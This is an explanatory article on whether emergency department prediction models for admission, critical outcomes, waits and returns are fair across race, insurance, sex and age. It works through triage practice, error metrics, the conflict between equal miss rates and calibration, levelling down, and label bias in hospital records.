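# Fairness of emergency department prediction models across race, insurance, sex and age

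## How emergency departments sort patients and what the models predict

Emergency department prediction models use what staff have recorded about a patient so far to estimate how likely a later event is, such as admission to a ward, a move to intensive care, a long wait, or a return visit within a few days. The older models are point scores that a nurse can add up by hand. Most of the newer ones use machine learning, in which a computer program sets the weight of each factor based on the records of past patients. Researchers who study fairness test whether the models are wrong more often for some patients than for others, by race, insurance, sex or age.

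"Unfair" can mean several things. A model may make more errors for one group of patients than for others. Hospitals may have treated that group worse in the years the model's records come from. The group may also get worse care, or better, once staff start acting on the model's output. Comparing error rates between groups doesn't measure either past treatment or the model's effect on care. How much harm an error does also depends on when in the visit the prediction comes and what staff do with it, so it helps to follow one patient through a visit.

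### From the door to a ward bed

Abdominal pain is the most common complaint in American emergency departments, which handled about 155 million visits in 2022 according to the CDC's *National Hospital Ambulatory Medical Care Survey*, a yearly sample of such visits. When a 58-year-old woman arrives with this complaint, for example, a nurse first triages her by asking what is wrong, measuring her pulse, temperature, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen level, and deciding how urgently she needs care.

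Most US departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) gives the nurse four questions to take in order:

1. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention right now, such as help with breathing? If so, level 1.
2. Is this a high-risk situation, or is the patient newly confused, in severe pain or in distress? If so, level 2.
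3. How many types of resource will the patient probably use? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, none means level 5.
4. Are the vital signs worrying? An adult with a pulse above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or oxygen saturation below 92% may move up.

The third question concerns types of resource, so a blood count and an electrolyte test count as one because both are laboratory work, while a blood count and a chest X-ray count as two. Pills, crutches and prescription refills do not count.

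The woman with abdominal pain is stable and will probably need blood tests and a scan, which puts her in level 3. Level 3 is so full because it includes almost everyone who is in no obvious danger but needs more than one kind of test. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) found that 61.4% of 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California were level 3. In the CDC survey, level 3 accounts for about half of the visits with a recorded level.

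Outcomes vary widely among level 3 patients. At one Boston hospital, 36% of level 3 visits ended in admission, and a little over 1% ended in death in hospital or a move to intensive care within 12 hours, based on counts in *Benchmarking emergency department prediction models with machine learning* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2022). The level assigned by the nurse doesn't distinguish between these patients, which is a large part of the case for adding a model.

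The level is also a quick judgement and often wrong. Nurses in the California hospitals had put only 65.9% of the patients who later needed a critical intervention in levels 1 or 2. The rest were undertriaged, meaning they got a less urgent level than their condition called for. Sax and colleagues found undertriage more often among Black patients. These figures concern the fourth version of the ESI; the 2023 handbook introduced the fifth. The Emergency Nurses Association also says that nurses in crowded departments have tended to let the number of free beds influence the level. The Boston models use the level as an input, so any distortion in it also enters their predictions.

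The woman then waits to see a clinician. The ESI sets no maximum waiting time, unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales. Nationally, the median wait in 2022 was 16 minutes, and the mean was 38 minutes because a minority of patients waited for hours. In about 1.9% of visits, nearly three million, the patient left before seeing a clinician.

Once a clinician has examined a patient and her test results are back, staff decide whether to admit her or send her home. According to the CDC, 11.5% of visits end in admission, ranging from 6% at ages 25 to 44 to 29% at 75 and over. Patients who need admission stay in the emergency department until a bed and a team are available, which is called boarding. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) describe matching patients to beds as a bottleneck, and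 cite work linking boarding delays to deaths in intensive care and to pneumonia in patients on ventilators.

### What each model predicts, and what a flag does

A model normally gives each patient a score between 0 and 100%. The hospital picks a threshold, and the model flags every patient who scores above it. A missed patient is one who scored below the threshold but still had the event.

Models for **admission** run at triage or shortly after, well before the doctor decides. A flag lets the hospital start looking for a bed while the patient is still having tests. A missed patient loses that head start, but a doctor will still examine her and can admit her whatever the score. Lett and colleagues treated misses as more serious than this, and tuned one of their methods on the assumption that a false discharge can do more harm than a false admission. That is reasonable if doctors consult the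 score when deciding whom to send home. If only the bed managers see it, a missed patient waits hours longer for a bed. False alarms also do harm, because unneeded admissions add to crowding and make other patients wait longer.

Models for **critical outcomes** also run at triage, and usually predict death in hospital or a move to intensive care within some hours. A flag can bring a doctor to the patient sooner. If the model misses a patient, her wait depends on the triage level the nurse assigned, which may understate the urgency for the sickest patients. Goto, Camargo and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Clinical Outcomes for Children During Emergency Department Triage*, studied 52,037 children's visits from the national survey and found that 46% of the children who died or went straight to intensive care had a triage level of 3, 4 or 5.

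Some models predict the **triage level**. Developers can train them to reproduce the level the nurse gave or a level assigned afterwards, based on the care the patient needed. Sax and colleagues used this second kind of level to measure triage mistakes. For these models, the equivalent of a miss is undertriage, which leaves the patient waiting behind people who are less ill.

A **long wait** is an odd thing to predict because the department itself produces it. Wang, Sambamoorthi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*, built such a model on 173,856 level 3 visits to a hospital in Fort Worth, Texas, where 48% of patients waited half an hour or more. The share was 21% when the department was quiet and 67% when it was badly overcrowded. Their example of a harmful miss is a patient with appendicitis for whom the model forecasts a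 short wait and who then waits a long time, delaying surgical care and antibiotics. But the harm comes from the wait, which would have been the same without the model. The miss deprives the patient only of whatever staff would have done in response to a warning. If they would have done nothing, being flagged more often than other people is no advantage.

The last common target is a **return within 72 hours**, which the model predicts just before the patient goes home. A flag gives the doctor a reason to look again at the discharge plan. If the model misses a patient who will return, that patient leaves on the original plan. The plan may have been fine, because people come back for many reasons and an early return is only a rough sign that the first visit went wrong. Returns are also hard to predict. On the figures that Xie and colleagues report, their best model would flag about 367 of every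 1,000 visits to catch 21 of the 33 that lead to a return, and no doctor could seriously reconsider more than a third of all discharges.

### Counting the errors

The same team's admission model makes a convenient worked example. With the threshold at a score of 47%, its results for 100 typical patients come to roughly this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 35 | 12 (missed) | 47 |
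| Not admitted | 14 (false alarms) | 39 | 53 |
| Total | 49 | 51 | 100 |

The *miss rate* is the share of patients with the event whom the model did not flag, here 12 of 47, or about 26%. Many papers call it the false negative rate, or report its complement, sensitivity. The *false alarm rate* is the share of patients without the event whom the model flagged, here 14 of 53, or about 26%. Its complement is specificity. *Precision* is the share of flagged patients who had the event, here 35 of 49, or 71%. The *base rate* is the share of all patients who had the event, here 47%.

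Lowering the threshold catches some of the 12 missed patients but adds to the 14 false alarms. The data don't determine where to set it. Xie and colleagues used a standard geometric rule that gives equal weight to the two error rates, which is fine for comparing models. A hospital that considers a missed patient worse than a false alarm would set the threshold lower.

Precision falls quickly as the event gets rarer. In the study by Goto and colleagues, only 0.3% of children had a critical outcome. Their neural network caught 78% of those children and wrongly flagged 17% of the others, so its precision was only about 1%. Out of 10,000 children, it would flag roughly 24 correctly and 1,700 incorrectly.

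Two further measures use the scores without a threshold. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency, so about 30% of the patients scored at 30% should have the event. This matters to a bed manager who wants to plan three beds for every ten such patients. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best-known models on the Boston data reach about 0.82 for admission, 0.88 for critical outcomes and 0.70 for returns.

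Papers usually lead with the AUROC, which can be high even when the model misses a much larger share of patients in one group than in another. Suppose three admitted patients from one group score 70%, 60% and 50%, three equally ill patients from a second group score 60%, 50% and 40%, and everyone else in the second group also scores ten points too low. The order within each group is the same, so each group has the same AUROC. If the second group is small, the AUROC for all patients together hardly changes either. But with a threshold of 47%, the model flags all three admitted patients in the first group and misses one of the three in the second.

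In Fort Worth, Wang and colleagues' model had an AUROC of 0.81 for men, for women, and for each of White, Black and Hispanic patients. But among patients who waited half an hour or more, it missed 24% of White patients, 24% of Black patients and 15% of Hispanic patients. The false alarm rates were 25% for White patients, 26% for Black patients and 38% for Hispanic patients. This pattern would be expected if Hispanic patients' scores were higher overall and the same threshold applied to everyone.

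### One hospital in Boston

Much of the research uses a single dataset, *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), which covers about 425,000 emergency stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, from 2011 to 2019. Any researcher who completes a training course and signs a data agreement can use it. The dataset includes the vital signs and complaint at triage, the ESI level, the drugs dispensed, the diagnoses and where the patient went next. It has had columns for race and gender since 2022, and age comes from a linked database of the same hospital's inpatients.

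Xie and colleagues used an early release of these records to build a benchmark with three standard tasks: predicting admission and critical outcome at triage, and predicting return within 72 hours at the end of the visit. The benchmark covers 441,437 adult visits and has a fixed test set of 88,287, so that teams can compare models on the same patients. Fairness researchers soon adopted it. For example, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) reused its code, tasks and thresholds in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*.

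MIMIC-IV-ED is popular because researchers lacked public alternatives. *Multimodal Clinical Monitoring in the Emergency Department (MC-MED)*, which introduced a newer dataset, describes MIMIC-IV-ED as the only public dataset of its kind at the time. Researchers have also used it for work beyond the three benchmark tasks. *An empirical study of machine learning robustness and scalability* used the 2023 release to predict diagnoses and where patients went after leaving the department.

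Results from this hospital may not generalize to others, because 47% of visits in the benchmark end in admission, compared with 11.5% nationally. The benchmark leaves out children, but that does not explain the gap, since the California hospitals admitted 12.3% of their adult patients. If the admission model in the table kept the same miss and false alarm rates at a hospital with the national admission rate, its precision (the share of flagged patients who are actually admitted) would drop from 71% to about 27%.

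The base rate also depends on which visits the researchers include. Lett and colleagues drew 160,016 visits from the same database, and 29.5% of them ended in admission. Two papers on MIMIC-IV-ED may therefore describe different populations, and a gap between groups in one may not appear in the other.

The records do not count a patient who goes to a different hospital the next day as a return, and Xie and colleagues warn that the data do not reliably capture deaths outside the hospital. Some groups are also small, even in a database of this size. The selection by Lett and colleagues has 427 visits by American Indian or Alaska Native patients, of which 152 ended in admission, so once part of the data has been used for training, a miss rate for that group would be calculated from very few people. When several papers find the same disparity in these records, their agreement is much weaker evidence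 than the same finding from several hospitals would be, because they have all studied the same nurses and doctors and largely the same patients.

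## Two definitions of a fair model: equal miss rates or equal meaning of a score

People who study the fairness of prediction models mostly hold one of two views of what makes a model fair, and a model usually can't satisfy both. On one view, a model is fair if it misses the same share of patients who need admission in every group, so that their chance of an early bed doesn't depend on race or sex. On the other, a model is fair if its scores are calibrated in every group, so that a score of 30% means the same risk for everyone.

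The dispute began outside medicine in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as White ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was right equally often for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the records of 6,150 of these defendants and showed that both claims were true. 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White defendants had reoffended, and with base rates that far apart, a high-risk rating that is right equally often for both groups must have different error rates.

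The same thing happens with an invented admission model that gives only two scores, 60% and 20%, both perfectly calibrated in groups A and B. The hospital flags everyone who scores above 50%. Half the patients in group A score 60%, but only a quarter of those in group B do, perhaps because group B is younger.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Score 60%, flagged | 50, of whom 30 need admission | 25, of whom 15 need admission |
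| Score 20%, not flagged | 50, of whom 10 need admission | 75, of whom 15 need admission |
| Base rate | 40% | 30% |
| Miss rate | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| False alarm rate | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Precision | 30 of 50 (60%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |

An auditor who checks only what the scores mean will find nothing wrong with this model, even though it misses patients in group B twice as often.

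### The case for equal miss rates

Hardt, Price and Srebro set out the standard definitions for this view in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). A model satisfies *equal opportunity* if it flags the same share of the people who have the event in every group. It satisfies *equalized odds* if the false alarm rates are also equal.

A woman in group B who needs a bed has a one in two chance that the hospital starts looking for one early, while an equally ill patient in group A has a three in four chance. She did not cause this difference and cannot change it. The model misses her when her recorded data don't distinguish her from patients who will go home. With one threshold for everybody, the harm from these misses falls on the patients whose data are least informative.

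Hardt and colleagues want to shift the burden of poor predictions to whoever runs the model. If a hospital has to keep miss rates equal, it will spend money and staff time on false alarms in any group that the model predicts badly, which gives it a reason to collect better data on that group. Without the rule, the hospital may never find it worthwhile to do this for a small group. The rule also never penalises accuracy, since a model that made no errors would satisfy it.

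Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. At the usual cutoff for a good loan, Black people who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than White or Asian people who would have repaid. Setting a separate cutoff for each race, so that equal shares of good borrowers qualified, left the lender with 92.8% of the maximum profit, compared with 99.3% under a single cutoff. Equalized odds, which requires both kinds of error to be equal across groups, left only 80.2%. To meet that requirement, they write, a model must classify everyone "as poorly as the hardest group". That would be a serious loss in a hospital, where it would mean fewer correct flags instead of less profit.

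In the invented example, the hospital could lower group B's miss rate to 25% by also flagging half of the group B patients who score 20%. Because these patients all have the same score, the hospital would have to pick them at random. Per 100 patients in group B, this would catch 7.5 more admissions but add 30 false alarms, lowering the group's precision from 60% to 36%.

Hardt and colleagues present the test for equal miss rates as a way to find problems that need a closer look, and they say that neither passing nor failing it settles whether a model is fair. They also say that the test depends on a reliable label, which here means trusting that the hospital admitted the right people.

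### The case for a score with one meaning

*Group calibration* means that a score is calibrated within each group separately. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) explains why people want it. Suppose that a score of 30% meant a 40% risk for Black patients and a 25% risk for White patients. A bed manager who noticed would have good reason to read the scores differently by race, and one who didn't notice would put Black patients too far down the list.

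*Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, describes a miscalibrated score as a different threshold for the group it gets wrong. Nobody chose this difference, and few people would defend it. If one group's scores are ten points too low, its patients need a true risk ten points higher than everyone else's before staff start looking for a bed.

The strongest argument for equal meaning of a score, though, is an objection to equal miss rates. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) hold that decision makers should estimate each person's risk as accurately as they can and then treat people with similar risks alike. Equalising miss rates breaks this rule. In the example, it meant flagging some group B patients with a 20% risk while ignoring group A patients with the same risk, which is hard to justify. Flagging a patient at 20% is worthwhile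 if missing an admission is more than four times as bad as raising a false alarm. If so, the hospital should flag the 20% patients in both groups, and otherwise in neither.

On this view, the miss rates differ because the groups contain different mixes of patients. Group B has fewer patients who look very ill on arrival, so more of its eventual admissions come from the large pool of people who looked fairly well. Statisticians call this *infra-marginality*, meaning that error rates depend on how risk is spread across the whole group, not only on how the model treats patients near the threshold. The waiting-time model from Fort Worth, which missed fewer Hispanic patients and gave them more false alarms, has the same pattern as group A. This pattern could come from a calibrated score if Hispanic patients really did face more long waits, or from a score that ran too high for them, and the error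 rates alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

I find the argument about patients with a 20% score partly convincing, but it relies on accepting the scores as given, which is a weakness of calibration.

 

A hospital could give every patient in group B a score of 30%. These scores would be perfectly calibrated, because 30% of the group do need admission, but the model would flag nobody in group B and miss all 30 admissions. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point with redlining, in which a bank scores applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. The scores can be calibrated for every race even though the bank rejects creditworthy people in poor areas. So besides being calibrated, a model must properly use the available information about each group. *Fairness in machine learning* likewise treats calibration as necessary but not sufficient for a fair procedure.

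### Equal shares flagged

A third definition, *demographic parity*, requires the model to flag the same share of every group. Few people defend it in emergency care because the need for admission varies widely with age and illness. At national admission rates, a model that flagged 11.5% of every age group would miss at least 60% of the patients aged 75 and over who needed admission, even if every flag in that group were correct. Nearly half of its flags for patients aged 25 to 44 would have to be wrong.

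Admission rates differ even more by severity of illness. In the Boston visits that Lett and colleagues studied, the hospital admitted 71% of patients at triage level 1 and 1% of those at level 4. Lett and colleagues rejected demographic parity because it would push predicted admission rates far from the observed ones. Hardt and colleagues also object that it would rule out even a perfect model, and that a hospital could satisfy it by flagging the right patients in one group and random patients in another.

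The best argument for demographic parity applies when nobody trusts the label. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, consider it justified where past records are probably prejudiced and there is no agreed truth to test against. The Boston hospital admitted 39% of White patients and 14% of Black patients. It is unclear how much of that gap reflects illness, but flagging equal shares of each group would assume that none of it does.

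### Why both definitions cannot hold at once

Chouldechova starts from an identity that holds for any model in any group:

false alarm rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the base rate. The formula comes from calculating false alarms as a share of all patients in two ways. The first is the false alarm rate times the share of patients without the event, 1 − p. The second is the share of all patients who are correctly flagged, p × (1 − miss rate), times the number of false alarms per correct flag, (1 − precision) / precision. Setting the two equal and dividing by 1 − p gives the formula.

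For group A, it gives (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.75, or 33%. For group B, it gives (0.3/0.7) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.5, or 14%. Both match the table.

If precision and the miss rate are the same in both groups, everything on the right is equal except p / (1 − p), so the false alarm rates must differ. With a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 25% in both groups, the false alarm rate would be 33% in group A and 21% in group B. Equal precision therefore rules out equalized odds when base rates differ, unless the model raises no false alarms. It doesn't rule out equal opportunity, which allows the false alarm rates to differ.

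Precision differs from calibration. In the example, calibration gives both groups the same precision only because there is a single score above the threshold. When there are many, a calibrated model can have higher precision in the group with more patients at the top of the scale. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a result about calibration itself, using average scores instead of a threshold. They required calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups among people with the event, and the same average score in both groups among people without it.

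The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of admissions. In group A, 50 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.2 = 40. Let y be the average score of the patients who need admission and x the average score of those who don't. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p

This is the equation of a straight line, and each base rate gives a different line. All the lines pass through the point x = 0, y = 1, and two different lines can cross only once. So two groups with different base rates can have the same x and y only when every patient who needs admission scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%. In the example, the averages are y = 50% and x = 33% for group A, and y = 40% and x = 26% for group B.

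All three conditions can hold only in two special cases, perfect prediction and equal base rates. With equal base rates, a hospital could meet them by giving every patient the same score, but that score would be useless. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model which nearly meets the three conditions must have nearly perfect predictions or nearly equal base rates, and emergency admission models have neither. The result applies however the scores are produced, including when a doctor estimates risks by judgment.

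*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) showed that it is sometimes possible to keep calibration while equalising only the errors that matter most, again measured by average scores. If nobody can improve the predictions for the worse-served group, the best remaining option is to withhold information about the other group by replacing the scores of randomly chosen members with the group average. In the example, lowering group A's average score for admitted patients from 50% to group B's 40% would require giving every patient in group A a score of 40%. With a threshold of 50%, the model would then flag nobody in group A. Pleiss and colleagues expected most practitioners to object to this method, especially in health care, and suggested choosing either calibration or equal errors.

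Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) showed in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* that a model can have both calibrated scores and equal error rates if the error rates only have to be equal for the flags at one threshold. Suppose that better data let the model give 46 of group B's patients a score of 49% and the other 54 a score of 14%, and that the hospital lowered the threshold to 45% for everyone. The scores would still be calibrated, and both groups would have a miss rate of about 25% and a false alarm rate of about 33%. Precision would be 60% in group A and 49% in group B, as the identity implies.

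This works only if the model has enough information about both groups, and only at the threshold the scores were designed for. Reich and Vijaykumar did it for COMPAS. Their result is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the average scores still differ between the groups, but it shows that "calibration and equal error rates are incompatible" is too strong as a general claim.

### Making the model worse for the better-served group

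A hospital can close a gap in miss rates by lowering the higher rate or raising the lower one, but raising the lower one helps nobody. In the example, the hospital could stop flagging a third of the group A patients who score 60%. Group A's miss rate would rise from 25% to 50%, the same as group B's. The model would miss ten more of every hundred patients in group A, who would lose their head start, and no patient in group B would benefit. The model would nevertheless satisfy equal opportunity, and its precision would still be 60% in both groups.

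Philosophers call this *levelling down*. Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary lung cancer model that misses cancer more often in Black patients than in White patients. The developers lower the risk threshold for Black patients until the extra false alarms become unacceptable. To close the remaining gap, they relabel some high-risk White patients as low risk. The only gain from this relabelling is equal miss rates, and more people now have undetected cancer.

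Levelling down can happen without the developer intending it. Software that enforces equal miss rates normally minimizes total errors, and levelling down often adds the fewest errors. In the example, bringing group B up to group A's standard adds 30 false alarms and removes 7.5 misses, a net increase of 22.5 errors. Bringing group A down to group B's standard adds 10 misses and removes about 7 false alarms, a net increase of about 3, so a program that counts all errors equally will level down.

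Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory examples from two fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard datasets about income and credit. In both, the software closed the gap between groups partly by improving results for the disadvantaged group and partly by worsening them for the other. Researchers often wouldn't notice the worsening, because they tend to report only the difference between groups, which is zero whether both groups have a miss rate of 25% or 50%.

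The usual reply is to stop requiring equal error rates and instead reduce the error rate of the worst-off group. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, look for the model whose highest group error rate is as low as possible. No group can do worse under this model than under the best model with equal error rates, because the rate all groups share in the equal-error model is also its highest, and the minimax model's highest rate is by definition no greater. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) adds that, unless all groups are equally predictable, equalising errors may mean raising one group's error without helping any other.

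Miss rates are not enough on their own, because a model can reduce every group's miss rate to zero by flagging everybody. Diana and colleagues therefore set a ceiling on each group's rate and minimise total errors within that limit. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a similar minimum standard for every group, and acknowledge that it will mean more false alarms for disadvantaged groups and more staff to follow them up. Lett and colleagues also chose to lower the highest miss rate in their admission models instead of equalising the rates, and balanced this against overall accuracy.

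A ceiling on miss rates seems a better target than equal miss rates for most hospital models. But it changes the original claim, because someone who thought it unjust that group B has twice group A's miss rate may still think so when the rates are 10% and 20%. It also doesn't answer Corbett-Davies and Goel, because a ceiling on group B's miss rate can still lead the hospital to flag a patient at 20% risk in one group and not in the other.

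### Alerts and bed lists

The right definition depends a good deal on what staff see. A yes-or-no alert for patients who may soon need intensive care doesn't show the doctor whether the score was 20% or 45%, so the score affects the patient only by triggering the alert or not. The miss rate measures how often the alert fails to appear for patients who need it, so it makes sense to compare it across groups and set a ceiling on it. Precision still matters a little, because if alerts are right 60% of the time for one group and 36% for another, doctors may learn to take the second group's alerts less seriously.

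A bed manager working down a ranked list needs calibration because she is comparing patients with one another. If scores run low for Black patients, those patients will wait longer for beds than White patients with the same risk. If a developer has raised Black patients' scores to even out the miss rates, the manager will hold beds for people who then go home. Lett and colleagues suggest group calibration for departments where boarding times already differ widely by race, and low miss rates where the worry is that doctors will wrongly send some groups home more often. They didn't decide which matters more for admission models in general, and want patients and communities to have a say. *Fair Machine Learning for Health Care*, a statement from co-author William La Cava's research group, the Cava Lab, similarly states that fair prioritising may matter more in triage, and error rates more in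 predicting individual treatment and outcomes.

The distinction is less clear when staff time is limited. In the example, the model flags 75 of the 200 patients and catches 45 admissions. If staff can handle only 75 flagged patients, the hospital must equalise the miss rates by no longer flagging about 12 group A patients who score 60% and instead flagging about 12 group B patients who score 20%. Both miss rates are then 42%. The model catches about seven fewer admissions in group A and two more in group B, so the total falls from 45 to about 40.

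Group A's loss helps group B here, so the objection to levelling down no longer applies. With only 75 places, minimising the worst group's miss rate instead leads to the same result. The hospital has to decide whether two more early beds for group B are worth seven fewer for group A, or find the staff to answer more alerts.

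## The argument that past admission and triage decisions are the wrong yardstick

Tests for equal miss rates and calibration both compare a model's output with a label, the recorded outcome for each patient. For an admission model, the label is whether staff admitted the patient. For many triage models, it is the level a nurse chose. The objection is that these labels reflect what staff decided, which may differ from what patients needed. If doctors admitted Black patients less often than equally ill White patients, a model that copied the doctors would look accurate for both groups.

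Suppose that two groups each have 100 patients, 40 of whom need admission. Staff admit all 40 in group A but only 32 of the 40 in group B, and send the other eight home. A model trained on these decisions flags three quarters of the admitted patients in each group and nobody else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Need admission | 40 | 40 |
| Admitted by staff | 40 | 32 |
| Flagged by the model | 30 | 24 |
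| Miss rate, measured against staff decisions | 25% | 25% |
| Miss rate, measured against need | 25% | 40% |

The model satisfies equal opportunity, and an auditor who has only the hospital's records will pass it. If staff admitted a share s of the patients who needed admission, the auditor measures a miss rate of m, and the model flags none of the patients whom staff wrongly sent home, then the model's miss rate among all patients who needed admission is 1 − s(1 − m). For group B, that is 1 − 0.8 × 0.75, or 40%.

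A better model that did flag those eight patients would do worse in the audit, because the auditor would count them as false alarms, lowering precision in group B from 100% to 75%. Checking calibration wouldn't reveal the problem either. If staff admit four in five of the group B patients who need a bed, a patient with a 50% chance of needing one has a 40% chance of getting one. A score of 40% would be perfectly calibrated against actual admissions but would underestimate the patient's chance of needing a bed by ten percentage points.

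This problem is usually called *label bias*. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) applies the idea to triage and cites the best-known example, a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues. They examined a program that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the program scored Black patients too low for how ill they were.

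The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but people disagree about whether s differs between groups in emergency care, and by how much. The evidence is indirect because nobody records need.

### Who gets an urgent level and a bed

In the most directly relevant study, *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay*, Coggan, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) analysed 389,835 adult visits from MIMIC-IV-ED, the Boston records used in much of the fairness research. They used the other recorded facts to estimate how likely the patient at each visit was to be Black, then paired visits by Black and White patients that had nearly the same estimate. The paired groups had similar complaints, pain scores, vital signs, and times and means of arrival. For admission, the researchers also matched on triage level, vital signs later in the visit and a severity score based on the diagnoses.

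They report odds ratios. The odds of admission are the number of patients admitted divided by the number not admitted, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. A ratio below 1 means the hospital admitted the first group less often than the second.

| | Triage level 1 or 2 | Admission | Long stay before admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black vs White | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.14 |
| Hispanic vs White | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.06 (could be chance) |
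| Asian vs White | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.03 (could be chance) |
| Men vs women | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.91 |

Without matching, 42% of visits by White patients and 27% of visits by Black patients ended in admission. An odds ratio of 0.74 would lower 42% to about 35%, so the recorded differences between patients account for roughly half of the raw gap. The raw gap was wider in the smaller selection that Lett and colleagues used.

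The total disparity for Black patients could be larger than either figure. The admission analysis pairs patients with the same triage level, so it measures only what happened after triage. If a nurse had understated a Black patient's urgency, the analysis would pair that patient with a White patient who was less ill. The severity score has a similar weakness because it depends on what doctors diagnosed. If doctors investigated Black patients less thoroughly, the score would understate how ill those patients were.

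Black patients had more stays of over six and a half hours before admission, but not before going home. This suggests a problem with getting a bed rather than slow service in general.

The Boston database has insurance data only for patients whom the hospital admitted, so nobody can use it to check whether uninsured patients were less likely to be admitted. In *Identifying Patient Subpopulations with Significant Race-Sex Differences in Emergency Department Disposition Decisions*, Lin, Argon and colleagues (2024) checked this for 93,987 level 3 visits to three departments in the southeastern United States. Patients without insurance had 23% to 28% lower odds of admission than those with commercial insurance, depending on the hospital. Patients on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, had higher odds than the commercially insured. African-American women had the lowest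 odds at all three hospitals. The odds also rose when average waits were longer, so the admission label depends partly on how busy the department was that day.

### The children's records

*Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (Coggan, Bischops and colleagues, 2025) used similar matching on 339,400 visits to a children's emergency department in Boston between 2019 and 2024. The hospital admitted 25.5% of non-Hispanic White children, 12.5% of non-Hispanic Black children and 12.2% of Hispanic children. After full adjustment, the odds ratio for admission compared with White children was 0.77 for Black children and 0.80 for Hispanic children.

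The gap arose at several stages of care. Black children had lower odds of being assigned level 2 (odds ratio 0.70), and those assigned level 2 had lower odds of admission than White children at the same level (0.86). After staff decided to admit them, Black children waited about 20 minutes longer to leave for the ward than matched White children, and Hispanic children waited about 11 minutes longer.

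Some children were affected much more than others:

- The gaps were widest among children with normal heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen level, and shrank as these readings became more abnormal.
- Black and Hispanic children with public insurance had lower odds of admission than White children with public insurance. Among privately insured children, the researchers found no significant gap.
- For Black children with abdominal pain the odds ratio was 0.48, and with vomiting 0.46. Both complaints leave a lot to the doctor's judgement.

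Unequal testing can also distort a label based on a diagnosis or an abnormal result, because an untested child counts as healthy. In these records, the matched comparison found no significant racial difference in how often doctors ordered laboratory tests. Hispanic children had fewer scans and X-rays than White children, and both Black and Hispanic children received intravenous drugs less often. Girls had more laboratory tests than boys and lower odds of admission after having them. At this hospital, a label based on imaging would therefore be more suspect than one based on laboratory tests.

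Coggan and colleagues then trained a model to predict admission for the same children's visits. Its AUROC was 0.92 at the start of the visit and 0.97 at the end. These are excellent figures for predicting doctors' decisions, but a model can reach them while reproducing every gap described above, because it is scored against those same decisions.

### Checking triage levels against later care

A lower triage level is a mistake only if the patient was sicker than the level implied, so several research groups have compared the level the nurse assigned with what happened later in the visit.

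Sax and colleagues judged triage at the 5.3 million Kaiser Permanente visits by the care patients later received. They counted a level 3 patient as undertriaged if the patient later had, for example, emergency ventilation, certain critical drugs or intensive care. They counted a level 2 or 3 patient as overtriaged if staff used fewer than two types of resource. Nurses undertriaged 4.0% of Black patients and 3.1% of White patients. After adjustment for vital signs, other illnesses, neighbourhood and hospital, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage and a 4.6% higher risk of overtriage than White patients. Compared with White women, Black men had a 41% higher risk of undertriage and a 9.9% higher risk of overtriage.

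Errors in both directions suggest that the triage levels were less informative for Black patients, as well as sometimes too low. But the overtriage figure could also reflect care that doctors withheld. If a nurse correctly expected a patient to need blood tests and a scan, and the doctor then skipped the scan, the method would count this as overtriage. Withheld care would also hide some undertriage, which would make 18.5% an underestimate.

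The Kaiser and Boston results differ for some groups. Women got urgent levels less often than men in Boston, but at Kaiser their risk of undertriage was 19% lower than men's. Hispanic patients got less urgent levels in Boston, but at Kaiser their risk of undertriage was about the same as that of White patients. Men with a given complaint may be critically ill more often, which would justify ranking them higher, and staff may also give women fewer critical treatments at equal need. The Kaiser method can't separate these explanations, because its yardstick consists largely of care that staff chose to give.

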